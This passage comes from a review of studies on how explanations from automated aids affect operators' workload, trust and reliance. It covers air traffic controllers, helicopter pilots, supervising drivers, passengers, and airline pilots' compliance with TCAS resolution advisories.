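Experts rated their understanding of why the program chose its solution the same with and without the heatmap, even for hard conflicts. This suggests that any relief the heatmap gave them did not come from explaining the program's reasons. Their confidence was slightly higher with the heatmap, but with nine people a difference of 0.33 could easily be chance.

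*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) combined all 21 participants' ratings of how much they wanted to keep using the tool and how much they liked its interface. On this combined measure, the plain display was significantly more acceptable than the heatmap (p = 0.033). The 2026 paper combines the same two ratings to measure willingness to use the tool, but reports a significant difference in favour of the heatmap.

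The two papers have the same number of participants, with the same ages and mix of men and women, so they almost certainly describe the same people. Leaving out the storyboard could change a p-value, but not which of the other two displays had the higher average. Cartocci and colleagues cite the earlier paper without discussing the contradiction. The project's data are online, so someone could resolve it. Until then, the claim that explanations made controllers more willing to use the system deserves little weight. The workload result doesn't depend on those answers, but it comes from the same small group.

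### What the experts feared

In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the plain display, as did six of the ten students. Three students preferred the heatmap and one the storyboard. The experts found the plain display clearer and thought it let them decide faster. They worried that the coloured areas would hide other information on the radar screen and hold their attention on one conflict while something else developed. Some objected to the red, which on their screens means that a controller must act at once.

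The interview and EEG findings may both be right, because the experiment left out much of what worried the experts. For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the display for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew their own solution. They had only one conflict to solve at a time and no other traffic to manage. One expert said a working controller has one second to understand a tool's proposal. A heatmap that reduces effort when people have at least 30 seconds to study it could still add effort in a busy sector.

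The experiment also produced no data on how fast or accurately participants solved the conflicts, as Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge. They still suggest that such displays could lead to fewer errors and quicker decisions, though several participants expected slower decisions.

### Null results and an increase

Other simulator studies mostly found no clear change in workload. The extra symbols on the helicopter pilots' head-up display did not significantly change workload, and neither did the display that showed Airbus pilots which limit was causing the force on their stick. In MAHALO, adding a diagram and text to a recommended turn had no significant overall effect. These experiments had at most 36 participants each, so they could have missed a moderate increase or decrease.

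Pushparaj, Reddy and colleagues (2023) found higher workload in *A multi-modal approach to measuring the effect of XAI*. They built an aid that predicts which runway exit a landing aircraft will take and explained each prediction by showing the three factors that contributed most. Twelve participants used it in 67 trials with unusual landings. The more transparent they found the aid, the more they trusted it, the higher their cognitive load was and the more complacent they became, even when the predictions were often wrong.

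This link between ratings and behaviour does not prove that the explanations caused the workload. People who studied the explanations hardest may have both worked more and found the aid more transparent. But there is little sign of a benefit to offset any extra workload. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) note in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* that this study found no evidence that the explanations were understandable or answered controllers' questions, and that its participants preferred the aid without them.

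Whether a study finds that explanations relieve workload can also depend on how it measures workload. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) describes an experiment outside aviation with 213 people and a system that recommends which settings to try next. Explanations in every format lowered ratings of mental demand on the NASA-TLX, but the combined score did not change significantly. That score includes six scales, and there is no reason to expect an explanation to affect some of them, such as physical demand. If mental demand fell by 12 points and nothing else changed, the combined score would fall by only 2. A study that reports only the combined score could therefore miss a drop in mental demand, which is the kind of relief an explanation should bring.

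### Help that follows the pilot's brain signals

If an explanation relieves some people and burdens others, a system could try to measure the operator's load and adjust to it. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit. The pilots worked through a nine-part checklist to prepare a Black Hawk helicopter for flight. Forehead sensors used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Ten times a second, software used these readings to classify the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded.

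Microsoft's PHI-3 language model then followed 28 rules to choose how to help. An overloaded pilot mainly saw a virtual hand pointing at the right control. An underloaded pilot also received text or speech with more background. Much of this help was instruction on what to do next, so only part of it counts as explanation. Each pilot also did the task with only the checklist and with help in a form the software picked at random. An alarm signaled errors in all three versions.

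| Measure | Adaptive help compared with the checklist alone | Adaptive help compared with random help |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of optimal working-memory load | About 2 times as high | About 4 times as high |
| Odds of optimal perceptual load | About 4 times as high | About a third lower |
| Odds of optimal attentional load | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Errors | About 55% more | No significant difference |
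| Time to finish | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The paper's abstract reports shorter completion times, but the difference from the checklist was not significant (p = 0.30). The increase in errors was significant (p = 0.023). Random help led to almost as many errors, which suggests that the errors came from the help itself rather than from how it adapted.

In interviews, pilots praised the adaptive version for giving them the right amount of information at the right moment. Wen and colleagues suspect that the pilots became complacent, following the tips and concentrating less than they had with the checklist. This would explain why their memory load looked better while they performed worse. It also casts doubt on the label "optimal", which is supposed to mean a state in which people perform well.

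The brain data are less certain than their p-values (below 0.001) suggest. They come from at most eight pilots, and technical problems spoiled some recordings from two of them. The software took ten readings a second, each using the previous ten seconds of signal, so neighbouring readings are nearly identical and add little new evidence. The language model also tended to confuse attention problems with perception problems, so it may have chosen the wrong kind of help. Even a better model would still have to keep pilots from following the tips without thinking.

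### Choosing the moment

Operators and researchers largely agree that the middle of a busy period is a bad time for an explanation. Hurter and colleagues recommended in 2022 that controllers see full explanations in the simulator, while they learn what the tool can and can't do. At work, they would see the plain display and could ask for more. In *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023), Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues also recommend giving controllers information when there is no conflict and they have less work.

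Using explanations in training also carries a risk. Two of the ARTIMATION experts warned that trainees who use the tool too early may copy its way of solving conflicts before developing their own. They would then find it harder to notice when the tool was wrong.

Fennedy and colleagues asked eight controllers from four countries when they would want an explanation from an imagined system that recommends solutions to conflicts. All eight wanted one for writing a report, and seven for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six strongly needed one when learning from the system, or when it treated two similar conflicts differently. They were less interested when the recommendation matched their own assessment. Most of these needs arise after the event, when reading an explanation doesn't take attention away from the traffic.

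Kent and colleagues designed a replay for their agent Mallard. It records each conflict, the strategy the agent chose and the resulting change of plan, and a controller or instructor can move back and forth along the timeline. Debriefing with the replay could show controllers where the agent tends to go wrong, so that they know what to check on the next shift, but it comes too late to help them with the recommendation that was wrong.

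Explanations can also come before an emergency. In one emergency that required a diversion, pilots who had seen hints during normal flight decided faster than those who had only a recommendation, although the evidence for this was weak.

Explanations on demand take the least time at the moment of decision. In the example at the start, the controller who would have checked one recommendation in ten reads one explanation instead of ten. Reading it takes 3 seconds, while working out the reasons would take 15. The ARTIMATION participants generally wanted access on demand, since they thought they would need the tool mainly in complex situations or under heavy load.

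The drawback is that people ask for an explanation only if they have a doubt or remember that they can. In DLR's test of its pilot assistant, several pilots forgot that they could open the page explaining a message. If a wrong recommendation looks right, the operator won't doubt it or open the explanation that might have revealed the error.

Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that the system explain more whenever it and the controller disagree, so the controller doesn't have to remember to ask. When time is short, they think it would be enough to show the separation the solution aims for, a single number that a controller can read at a glance and compare with the radar. But if the controller and the system make the same mistake, they won't disagree, and the system won't give the fuller explanation.

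All this advice comes from interviews, workshops and experiments on other questions. None of these studies tested whether changing only the timing of an explanation affects operators' workload or errors.

### Less effort or less checking?

ARTIMATION also built a system to choose the moment automatically. *Transparent Artificial Intelligence and Automation to Air Traffic Management Systems*, on the EU research site CORDIS, reports that the system uses brain signals to switch between levels of explanation as the operator's workload, stress and acceptance change. Another project, CODA, adapts automation to a prediction of the controller's mental state and reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue. Its tests are at an early stage and focus more on how to divide tasks between people and machines than on what to explain.

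If such a system removes detail from its explanations when workload is high, controllers will lose the reasons for a recommendation when they may be most likely to accept a bad one. At Shannon, controllers accepted more recommendations in heavy traffic than in light traffic, possibly because they were less critical when busy.

A low workload reading is no easier to interpret, because the controller may have understood the solution at once or stopped examining it. Some ARTIMATION participants said that controllers who trusted the tool might carry out its suggestions without checking them. Pilots using NASA's landing planner checked less once they could see its estimate of success.

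Researchers can tell the two accounts apart only if they record what operators look at and whether they catch wrong recommendations, as well as their workload. Cartocci and colleagues do not describe any deliberately wrong solutions, so the lower index they report fits either account.

Higher workload does not guarantee careful checking. In the runway-exit study by Pushparaj and colleagues, cognitive load and complacency rose together. Participants may have spent their effort reading the explanation instead of watching the aircraft.

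## What do explanations do for drivers and passengers in simulated driving?

The controllers who tested the heatmap had at least 30 seconds to study each conflict. A driver often has only two or three seconds between a collision warning and the crash, which leaves little time to take in an explanation. Passengers in a self-driving car have more time, but they usually can't act on what they learn.

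Studies of explanations in cars put people in one of three roles, and reliance means something different in each.

| Role | What the person controls | What relying on the car means | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned driver | Steering and brakes | Responding to a warning, and carrying on when there is none | Braking hard for a false alarm, or looking away because no alarm has sounded |
| Supervising driver | Nothing, until they take over from the automation | Leaving the automation in control | Failing to take over when the car misses a hazard |
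| Passenger | Nothing | Being willing to ride | Riding in a car that drives badly |

Passengers have no decision to make once the ride has begun, so studies of them measure opinions, such as comfort or the wish to take control. A message that calms a passenger does some good if the car drives well. But if the same message calms a supervising driver, the driver may react too late when the car is heading for a pedestrian.

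### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports an early experiment that tested short spoken messages on 64 students at Stanford University. The students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from part of a Ford Mustang. They steered and braked themselves, but the car also braked automatically when debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared.

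One group of 16 heard nothing before the car braked. The other three groups heard a voice about a second before the braking. It told one group what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and the third both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead").

The researchers compared collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic light violations, driving time and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the number of times the car ran over the edge differed significantly. Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" did so 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Among drivers who were not told that the car was braking, hearing the reason made no difference. The reason may therefore have helped mainly by undoing the harm of announcing the action alone.

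Koo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. The result is also fragile, because the reported F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, and correcting for six measures raises it to about 0.065. The experiment could not show whether giving drivers a reason makes them brake sooner, since the car did the braking.

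Drivers accepted the system more when the message included a reason. The paper reports that they felt worst about the full message, although they drove most safely with it. The claim about their feelings is hard to assess because the paper is inconsistent about whether a high score on its emotion scale is good or bad.

Explanations have more time to help when the aim is to teach, because a learner can apply them on the next lap, unlike a driver facing an obstacle. In *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving* (Kaufman, Costa and Kimani, 2024), 41 people learned race-track driving in a simulator from an AI coach. Four groups received different combinations of "what" and "why" information, heard or seen. Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, concludes from this experiment that a coach's messages should fit the task and how much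 the learner can take in.

### Showing a supervising driver what the car has missed

Many cars now steer and keep their distance while the driver watches the road. When the car misses a hazard, it usually gives no alarm because the software that triggers the alarm hasn't detected anything. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied whether a display can help drivers notice these silent failures.

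Forty-eight drivers used a simulator that moved like a car and could project graphics onto the view of the road. One group of 12 saw no graphics, a second saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw a green line for the car's planned path over the next 3 to 5 seconds, and the fourth saw both the boxes and the line. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Each time, the display either left out the box or drew the path straight through the hazard. A driver who noticed this could take over by braking or steering.

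After each event, drivers rated their awareness of the situation and their trust in the car. Awareness averaged 5.2 out of 7 across all drivers, and those who saw boxes rated theirs 0.61 points higher than those with no display. Trust averaged 45.7, and was 15.5 points higher with the planned path and 20.8 points higher with both displays. The higher trust may not be good, because drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to deal with a hazard.

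The type of display made no significant difference to whether drivers took over in time (p = 0.2). They did so in 85% of the events the paper counts. But with 12 drivers per display, the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

Wang and colleagues then split each display's effect on takeovers into the part that works through drivers' awareness and the part that does not. The awareness part was positive and significant for all three displays, so they conclude that the displays helped by making drivers more aware. But for the planned path, the awareness part was +0.33 on the model's scale and the other part was −0.34, so the total effect was almost zero. For the boxes, the two parts were +0.43 and +0.01, which makes boxes the more promising design.

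The timing is also a problem, because drivers rated their awareness after they knew whether they had avoided the hazard. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may feel more aware than someone who has just hit one, so success could have raised the ratings, instead of awareness causing the success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

Lighting and visibility mattered more than the display. Drivers took over with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. They had about 0.6 seconds less at night than by day, and about a second more when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden at first. The paper's discussion states that drivers were more aware at night, but its table shows they were less aware.

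The simulator paused as soon as a driver took over, so the experiment did not record whether the driver avoided the hazard safely. A driver who grabs the wheel quickly can still swerve into another car. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) argues more generally that the speed of a takeover does not show how safe it was, because safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation.

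### Other displays for supervising drivers

Other experiments have found better responses. Wang and colleagues cite one in which drivers handled silent failures better when they could see the car's planned path on the windscreen. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, cite another in which a display at the edge of the driver's vision showed the car's uncertainty. The display reduced workload and improved takeovers, perhaps because drivers could notice it without looking away from what they were doing.

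Earlier work also shows the split between awareness and trust. According to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), showing the car's planned path raised trust in one experiment, while showing the predicted paths of other road users raised mental load. In another, colouring the objects in the scene improved awareness without changing trust or mental load. Colouring objects draws the driver's eyes to the traffic, whereas displaying a planned path mainly shows that the car has a plan.

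A box around an object can also mislead, because a car that detects a hazard may not brake for it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes simulated tests of an AI driving model. The researchers could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal signals whether there was a hazard ahead. Yet in 24 scenes where the model had to brake for a stopped car, it slowed by only about 2 metres per second and hit the car in 13. A driver who saw a box around the stopped car might reasonably have expected the automation to stop. Showing the planned path along with the boxes could reveal this mismatch, but in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, drivers who saw both rated their awareness lower than those who saw only boxes.

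The display must also be accurate about what the car detects. Drivers take the dashboard lane symbol to mean that the car detects the lane markings, but *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) points out that earlier research had not established how accurate this symbol is. If the symbol stays on after the car stops detecting the markings, the driver has less reason to check than if there were no symbol.

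### When the explanation is wrong and the driving is right

A car can drive correctly and still give a false reason for its actions, since the software that writes the explanation may be separate from the software that drives. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) studied how such errors affect passengers. In the study, 232 people watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds online, with explanations in speech and on the dashboard.

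Each participant saw nine scenes in three versions, with identical driving but different explanations. In one scene, the car slowed for a pedestrian, and the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist. The third gave the same wrong reason and also the wrong action, a merge to the right.

| | Correct explanation | Right action, wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
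|---|---|---|---|
| Would prefer to rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Comfort in relying on it (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |

All the differences between versions were significant. People lost confidence in the driving itself, even though it had not changed. They lost more confidence when the false announcement described a move that would have caused a crash.

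One could call this underreliance, since the car drove well every time, but it is not irrational. A car that misidentifies a pedestrian as a cyclist may also mispredict how fast that person will move, and a passenger cannot know from one good drive that the error is harmless. In real cars, the same fault may often cause both wrong explanations and bad driving.

Real passengers would probably react less to errors in the explanations than the participants did. Participants saw the same drive three times with different explanations, which made the errors hard to miss. Afterwards they said the accuracy of the explanations had mattered more to their choices than the car's driving ability. Kaufman and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the experiment drew attention to the explanations. The experiment also did not measure what anyone would do in a moving car. Participants' general trust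 in self-driving cars was about the same before and after the experiment, so the loss of confidence may not last beyond the ride.

### Should the car admit what it got wrong?

A designer could hide some errors by making explanations vaguer. For example, if the car confuses a van with a bus, "vehicle" is still correct. Omeiza and colleagues tested this with 39 people, who each took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality headset. Participants could press a button when they felt confused, anxious or unsafe, but could not take control of the car.

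On one ride, the spoken explanations used only general words such as "vehicle", "road user" and "traffic sign". The other two used specific ones, such as "van" or "cyclist". One of these rides included 1 wrong explanation out of 22, and the other included 12 out of 24. The car drove safely on all three. Passengers then rated their feelings from 1 to 7:

| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
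|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wanted to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the other rides. They pressed the button an average of 4.9 times on that ride, compared with 1.6 on the specific ride with one error and 2.3 on the vague ride. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but felt the need to keep checking that the car was making the right decisions.

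According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations made passengers feel less safe, but the results do not support this. Passengers felt almost as safe on the vague ride as on the specific ride with one error, and felt safety on the vague ride did not differ significantly from either specific ride. Passengers wanted to take over significantly more on the specific ride with many errors than on the vague ride, but the difference between the two specific rides was not significant. Each kind of explanation also had its own route through the simulated town, so some of the differences may come from the routes.

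There is a case for giving vague explanations to a passenger who can't intervene, as long as the car drives safely, because knowing about harmless errors causes worry without preventing anything. The case is much weaker for a supervising driver. If the car announces that a green light is switched off, as it did on one of these rides, the driver learns that the car's perception is faulty and can watch the next junction more carefully. A vaguer explanation that mentioned only a "traffic sign" would hide this error.

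### What people ask about a car's decisions

Designers usually choose which questions an explanation answers, but Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, let people ask their own. Seventeen drivers each watched six half-minute videos as if they were passengers in a self-driving car. Two videos showed ordinary driving, two near-crashes and two crashes. After each video, participants could ask the car questions in a chat window, where a hidden researcher wrote the answers.

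Participants asked more than 300 questions, about three per video. Many wanted to know what state the car was in and what it was doing. Others challenged its decisions after a crash or near-crash, looking for answers that would restore their trust. Participants also asked what self-driving cars can do and how they work in general, which an explanation of one braking manoeuvre would not cover.

The videos actually came from cars with human drivers. In one crash in the dataset, a driver looked away to search the glove compartment and ran over a kerb. People who believed software had made such a mistake may have asked different questions than they would about a real self-driving car.

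In a second experiment, 83 people saw driving videos with no explanation, a written explanation, a chance to ask questions, or both. People who got the written explanation and could also ask questions understood the car's decisions better than people who got no explanation and people who could only ask questions. The text may have helped people ask better questions by pointing out things they hadn't noticed.

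All these questions came after the drive. A supervising driver who has only a second to react cannot hold a conversation, so such answers are more useful for learning about a car than for handling an emergency.

### Models that describe hazards in words

Vision-language models take in images as well as text and can describe a road scene in ordinary sentences. Kim and Park (2025), in *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance*, built such a system around GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They showed 45 experienced drivers three scenes, including a pile-up in bad weather, and asked them to describe the danger and suggest responses. The drivers then read what the system had written about the same scenes. Their trust, measured by questionnaire, was higher afterwards than before.

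The drivers filled in the first questionnaire before they saw any of the system's answers, and nobody drove with the system, so the rise shows only that three answers made a good impression. The system's advice about an overturned truck was 82 words long, which would take about half a minute to hear.

The model in *UniDrive* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs its description with a box around the object that creates the risk, so a person can see at once whether the description refers to something real. People rated its output as more interpretable and trustworthy than that of competing models, but again they judged the descriptions without driving.

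*Visionary Co-Driver* (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify people and vehicles at the roadside that could become dangerous. It marks them on a head-up display, taking into account where the driver is looking. In a study with 41 drivers, the system improved their perception of risk. This is useful if it makes drivers look at the right pedestrian earlier, though they may still not brake in time.

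Liking a description is even weaker evidence. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024), 231 people received the rules that a simulated self-driving car followed on a motorway. Some saw them as a decision tree, and others saw the same rules as ordinary text or a short computer program. People rated text as easier to use than the tree, but those who saw the tree were better at predicting what the car would do next.

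A manufacturer that chose its explanations by customer ratings would therefore have picked the format that left people less able to predict what the car would do. Prediction scores don't measure how well people drive, so to find out whether a description makes driving safer, researchers would have to give drivers the same hazards with and without it, include some wrong descriptions, and record where the drivers look, when they brake and whether they crash.

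### False alarms with reasons

Models asked to look for any "hazard" tend to report danger where there is none. *Vision and Language* (2026) reports fewer false alarms when a model was asked to look for specific categories of hazard instead.

Naming the category could help the driver too. A driver who hears "Cyclist on the right" can glance to the right, see that the cyclist is on a separate path, and ignore the alarm. With only a tone, the driver would have to search the whole road. Hearing the reason for a false alarm might also make it easier to forgive, because it shows the driver what the system got wrong.

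On the other hand, the reason can be wrong even when the warning is right. Kaufman and colleagues found that a false reason reduced confidence even when the car had acted correctly, so a warning that misidentifies a pedestrian as a cyclist might harm trust more than a plain tone would. None of the driving experiments described here combined explanations with false collision warnings, so they don't show which effect is stronger or whether reasons would keep drivers from ignoring the next alarm.

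### Does the reason arrive too late?

Critics of explained warnings can argue that drivers have little time to take in an explanation. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) describes a learned system that warns drivers an average of 2.8 seconds before a collision, compared with 2.1 seconds for an improved time-to-collision calculation. Drivers use much of that time to respond. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) cites median response times of 1.38 seconds in daylight and 1.63 seconds at night.

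Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour towards a stationary obstacle, and the warning comes 2.8 seconds before impact, at a distance of 39 metres. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, during which the car travels 21 metres, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs about 14 metres to stop and has 18, which leaves 4 metres to spare. If the driver takes another half a second to take in the reason for the warning, only 11 metres remain for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 22 kilometres per hour.

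Half a second is long enough to say only one or two words, and the full message that Koo and colleagues used has seven. The software may also need time. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that most driving systems built on vision-language models are either slow or describe the scene too generally to identify a collision early.

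Drivers need not wait for the explanation before they act, though the objection assumes they do. A tone can start the response while a short phrase such as "Obstacle ahead" or a mark on the windscreen guides the driver's eyes. An experiment could test whether people brake first and interpret later by comparing braking times after a plain tone and after a tone with a reason.

Supervising drivers often get more time when the automation asks them to take over. In an experiment described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request came 7 seconds before the car would have reached a collision ahead. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes an experiment that gave drivers 4 to 10 seconds. A review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), found an average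 takeover time of 2.72 seconds across studies. A typical driver given 7 seconds would therefore have more than 4 left, enough to hear a short reason and use it to choose between braking and changing lanes.

That average covers very different situations, since the studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the review warns that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. In a silent failure, the car issues no takeover request, so it can't give a reason with one. The driver can learn of the problem only from the road or from a display that was already on before the failure.

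## How do people respond to collision advice in real traffic?

Researchers can give every pilot or driver the same hazard in a simulator, but in real traffic they have to wait for one, and the wait is long for airliners. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, counted one resolution advisory (RA) for every 6,567 flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive an RA about every nine years.

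When an aircraft's collision avoidance system (TCAS) issues a resolution advisory (RA), the transponder also sends it to radar stations on the ground, so researchers can compare the instruction with what the aircraft did next. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses a year of these radar recordings, covering more than nine million flight hours. It examines 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least 8 seconds. The researchers could score compliance for 1,032 of them. The rest only required pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds, and the radar message does not include those limits.

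About two thirds of the 1,176 RAs were instructions to level off. In a typical case, an aircraft is climbing fast towards its assigned altitude while another flies 1,000 feet above that altitude. The pilots intend to stop in time, but TCAS predicts a collision from the closing speed.

### Two ways to score a response

The first scoring method, Method A, compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required one at a fixed time after the RA. At 8 seconds, pilots had followed only 38% of the RAs. In 34% of cases, the aircraft was moving opposite to the required direction.

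This method is harsh on aircraft that have to change their vertical speed a lot. TCAS allows a 5-second delay, and the quarter of gravity it then assumes changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells the pilot to level off. If the pilot responds exactly as TCAS assumes, the climb rate at the 8-second mark is

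2,100 − 3 × 483 = 651 feet per minute

The aircraft is still climbing, so Method A scores the response as opposite, although the aircraft will be level about a second later.

Method B compares the vertical speed with what the pilot could have achieved by then, allowing a tolerance of 300 feet per minute. In this example, any climb rate up to 951 feet per minute counts as following the resolution advisory. Method B scores a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction.

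| | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | Not a separate category | Not a separate category | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The choice of method matters most for opposite responses, which are the most dangerous. Of 759 RAs to level off, 315 counted as opposite at 8 seconds under Method A, and one under Method B. In 2020, before Method B existed, Drozdowski and Michalski wrote that the pilots in these cases increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it. The Method B result suggests that almost none did, and that most were levelling off late or had not yet finished.

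Method B gives less reassuring results for RAs to climb or descend. At 8 seconds, pilots were fully following 30% of the climb RAs and 34% of the descend RAs, and almost a quarter of each type had no measurable response. Of the 35 climb RAs with no response at 8 seconds, 13 had ended by 12 seconds. Of the other 22, 20 still had no response, and in two the aircraft was moving the wrong way.

Under Method A, compliance improved between 8 and 12 seconds. The number of RAs that pilots were following rose from 391 to 482, so the improvement is not explained by the loss of some short RAs that had ended by then. Drozdowski and Michalski wrote in 2020 that almost a third of RAs were still not flown correctly. The share is about 45% if it includes the 11% in which pilots climbed or descended faster than required, which can bring the aircraft close to a third aircraft.

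### Why the published figures differ

Summaries of this study give compliance rates from 38% to 59%. FlightGlobal reported the 38% from the first edition, which used only Method A. SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, last modified in March 2025, gives the results of both methods. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* gives a correct response rate of 58.7%, close to Method B's 59% for airlines alone, compared with 40% for business aircraft. All these rates come from the same year of radar data, so the higher ones do not mean that pilots have improved.

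The totals for the two methods also cover different sets of RAs. Method B's total covers 894 RAs because it counts only 624 of the 759 RAs to level off. This matches the number of RAs to level off that lasted at least 16 seconds, which gave pilots more time to respond. But adding up the study's breakdown for all 1,029 RAs to climb, descend or level off also gives 55%, so the omission hardly affects the result.

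IATA, the international airline association, recommends that airlines use Method B on their own flight recordings, and planned to add the method to a shared database in 2025. Flight recordings are more precise than radar, which updates an aircraft's position only about every 4 seconds. IATA's *SIRM Insights* describes an analysis of TCAS events from April 2022 to March 2024, but notes that few airlines had contributed data.

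### Is ignoring an RA always a mistake?

Radar shows what the aircraft did but not why. The crew may have misunderstood the RA, followed a controller's instruction instead, or seen the other aircraft and judged that it would pass safely. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons, but they found evidence against the common explanation that pilots ignore RAs mainly at low altitude, where they can more easily see the other aircraft. Above 29,000 feet, Method A classified only 4 of 28 climb RAs as followed.

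They also compared vertical separation in encounters where the aircraft came within a nautical mile of each other horizontally. Under Method B, the two aircraft that followed a climb RA averaged 625 feet. The 17 that did not respond averaged 297 feet, and the smallest separation was 24 feet. The samples are too small to give a reliable estimate of the benefit, but the difference is in the expected direction.

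A compliance rate also excludes pilots who receive no RA because TCAS is in the wrong mode. In 14 days of recordings, 696 of 122,068 airline flights (0.6%) spent at least five minutes above 10,000 feet in a mode that announces nearby traffic but never issues an RA. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of these crews selected this mode by mistake. The traffic display still works in this mode, so a crew may not notice that they won't receive RAs.

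Londner and Moss analysed a much larger set of 80,955 encounters that began with a resolution advisory to climb or descend, recorded by radar around large US airports between 2008 and 2016. They counted a response if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the instructed rate was 1,500. Even by this loose standard, pilots responded in only 56% of cases.

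Much of the non-compliance occurred on approaches to parallel runways, where TCAS often gives unnecessary alerts and pilots can often see the other aircraft. Excluding those approaches, the response rate was 62%. Pilots were also less likely to respond when the RA told them to reverse their climb or descent. They complied in 47% of these cases away from parallel runways and in only 7% on parallel approaches. Following a climb RA during an approach usually means abandoning the landing.

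US rules let pilots disregard an RA if following it would be dangerous, or if they have definitely identified the other aircraft and can stay safely apart. Some pilots who did not respond were therefore using their judgement as the rules intend. When pilots did not respond, the aircraft often passed 500 or 1,000 feet apart vertically, which are normal planned separations. Not responding counts as underreliance only when the RA was needed, and radar data cannot reliably identify those cases.

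However, pilots do not seem to limit their non-compliance to harmless cases. Londner and Moss used their data to predict how likely pilots would be to respond in almost four million simulated encounters, most of them far more dangerous than those on the radar recordings. The collision risk was higher with these individual predictions than when every pilot had the same average chance of responding to a climb or descend RA, because pilots were predicted to respond less often in the encounters where responding would help most.

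Pilots can follow the same overall share of resolution advisories (RAs) but prevent different numbers of near collisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose two groups of encounters are the same size, and RAs could prevent one near collision in the first group and five in the second. If pilots follow 66% of the RAs in each group, they prevent about four near collisions. If they follow 90% in the first group and 42% in the second, they still follow 66% overall but prevent only three.

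### Why did pilots comply more in a simulator?

*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found much higher compliance when airline pilots flew a simulator in busy traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth. On average, the pilots complied for 96.6% of the time a resolution advisory lasted, and they complied fully in 68% of runs.

These two figures are consistent if the pilots who did not fully comply missed only a small part of the RA. If both averages cover the same runs, pilots in the other 32% of runs complied for about 89% of the time. A score based on duration includes this partial compliance, whereas a score that requires full compliance counts each of these runs as a failure.

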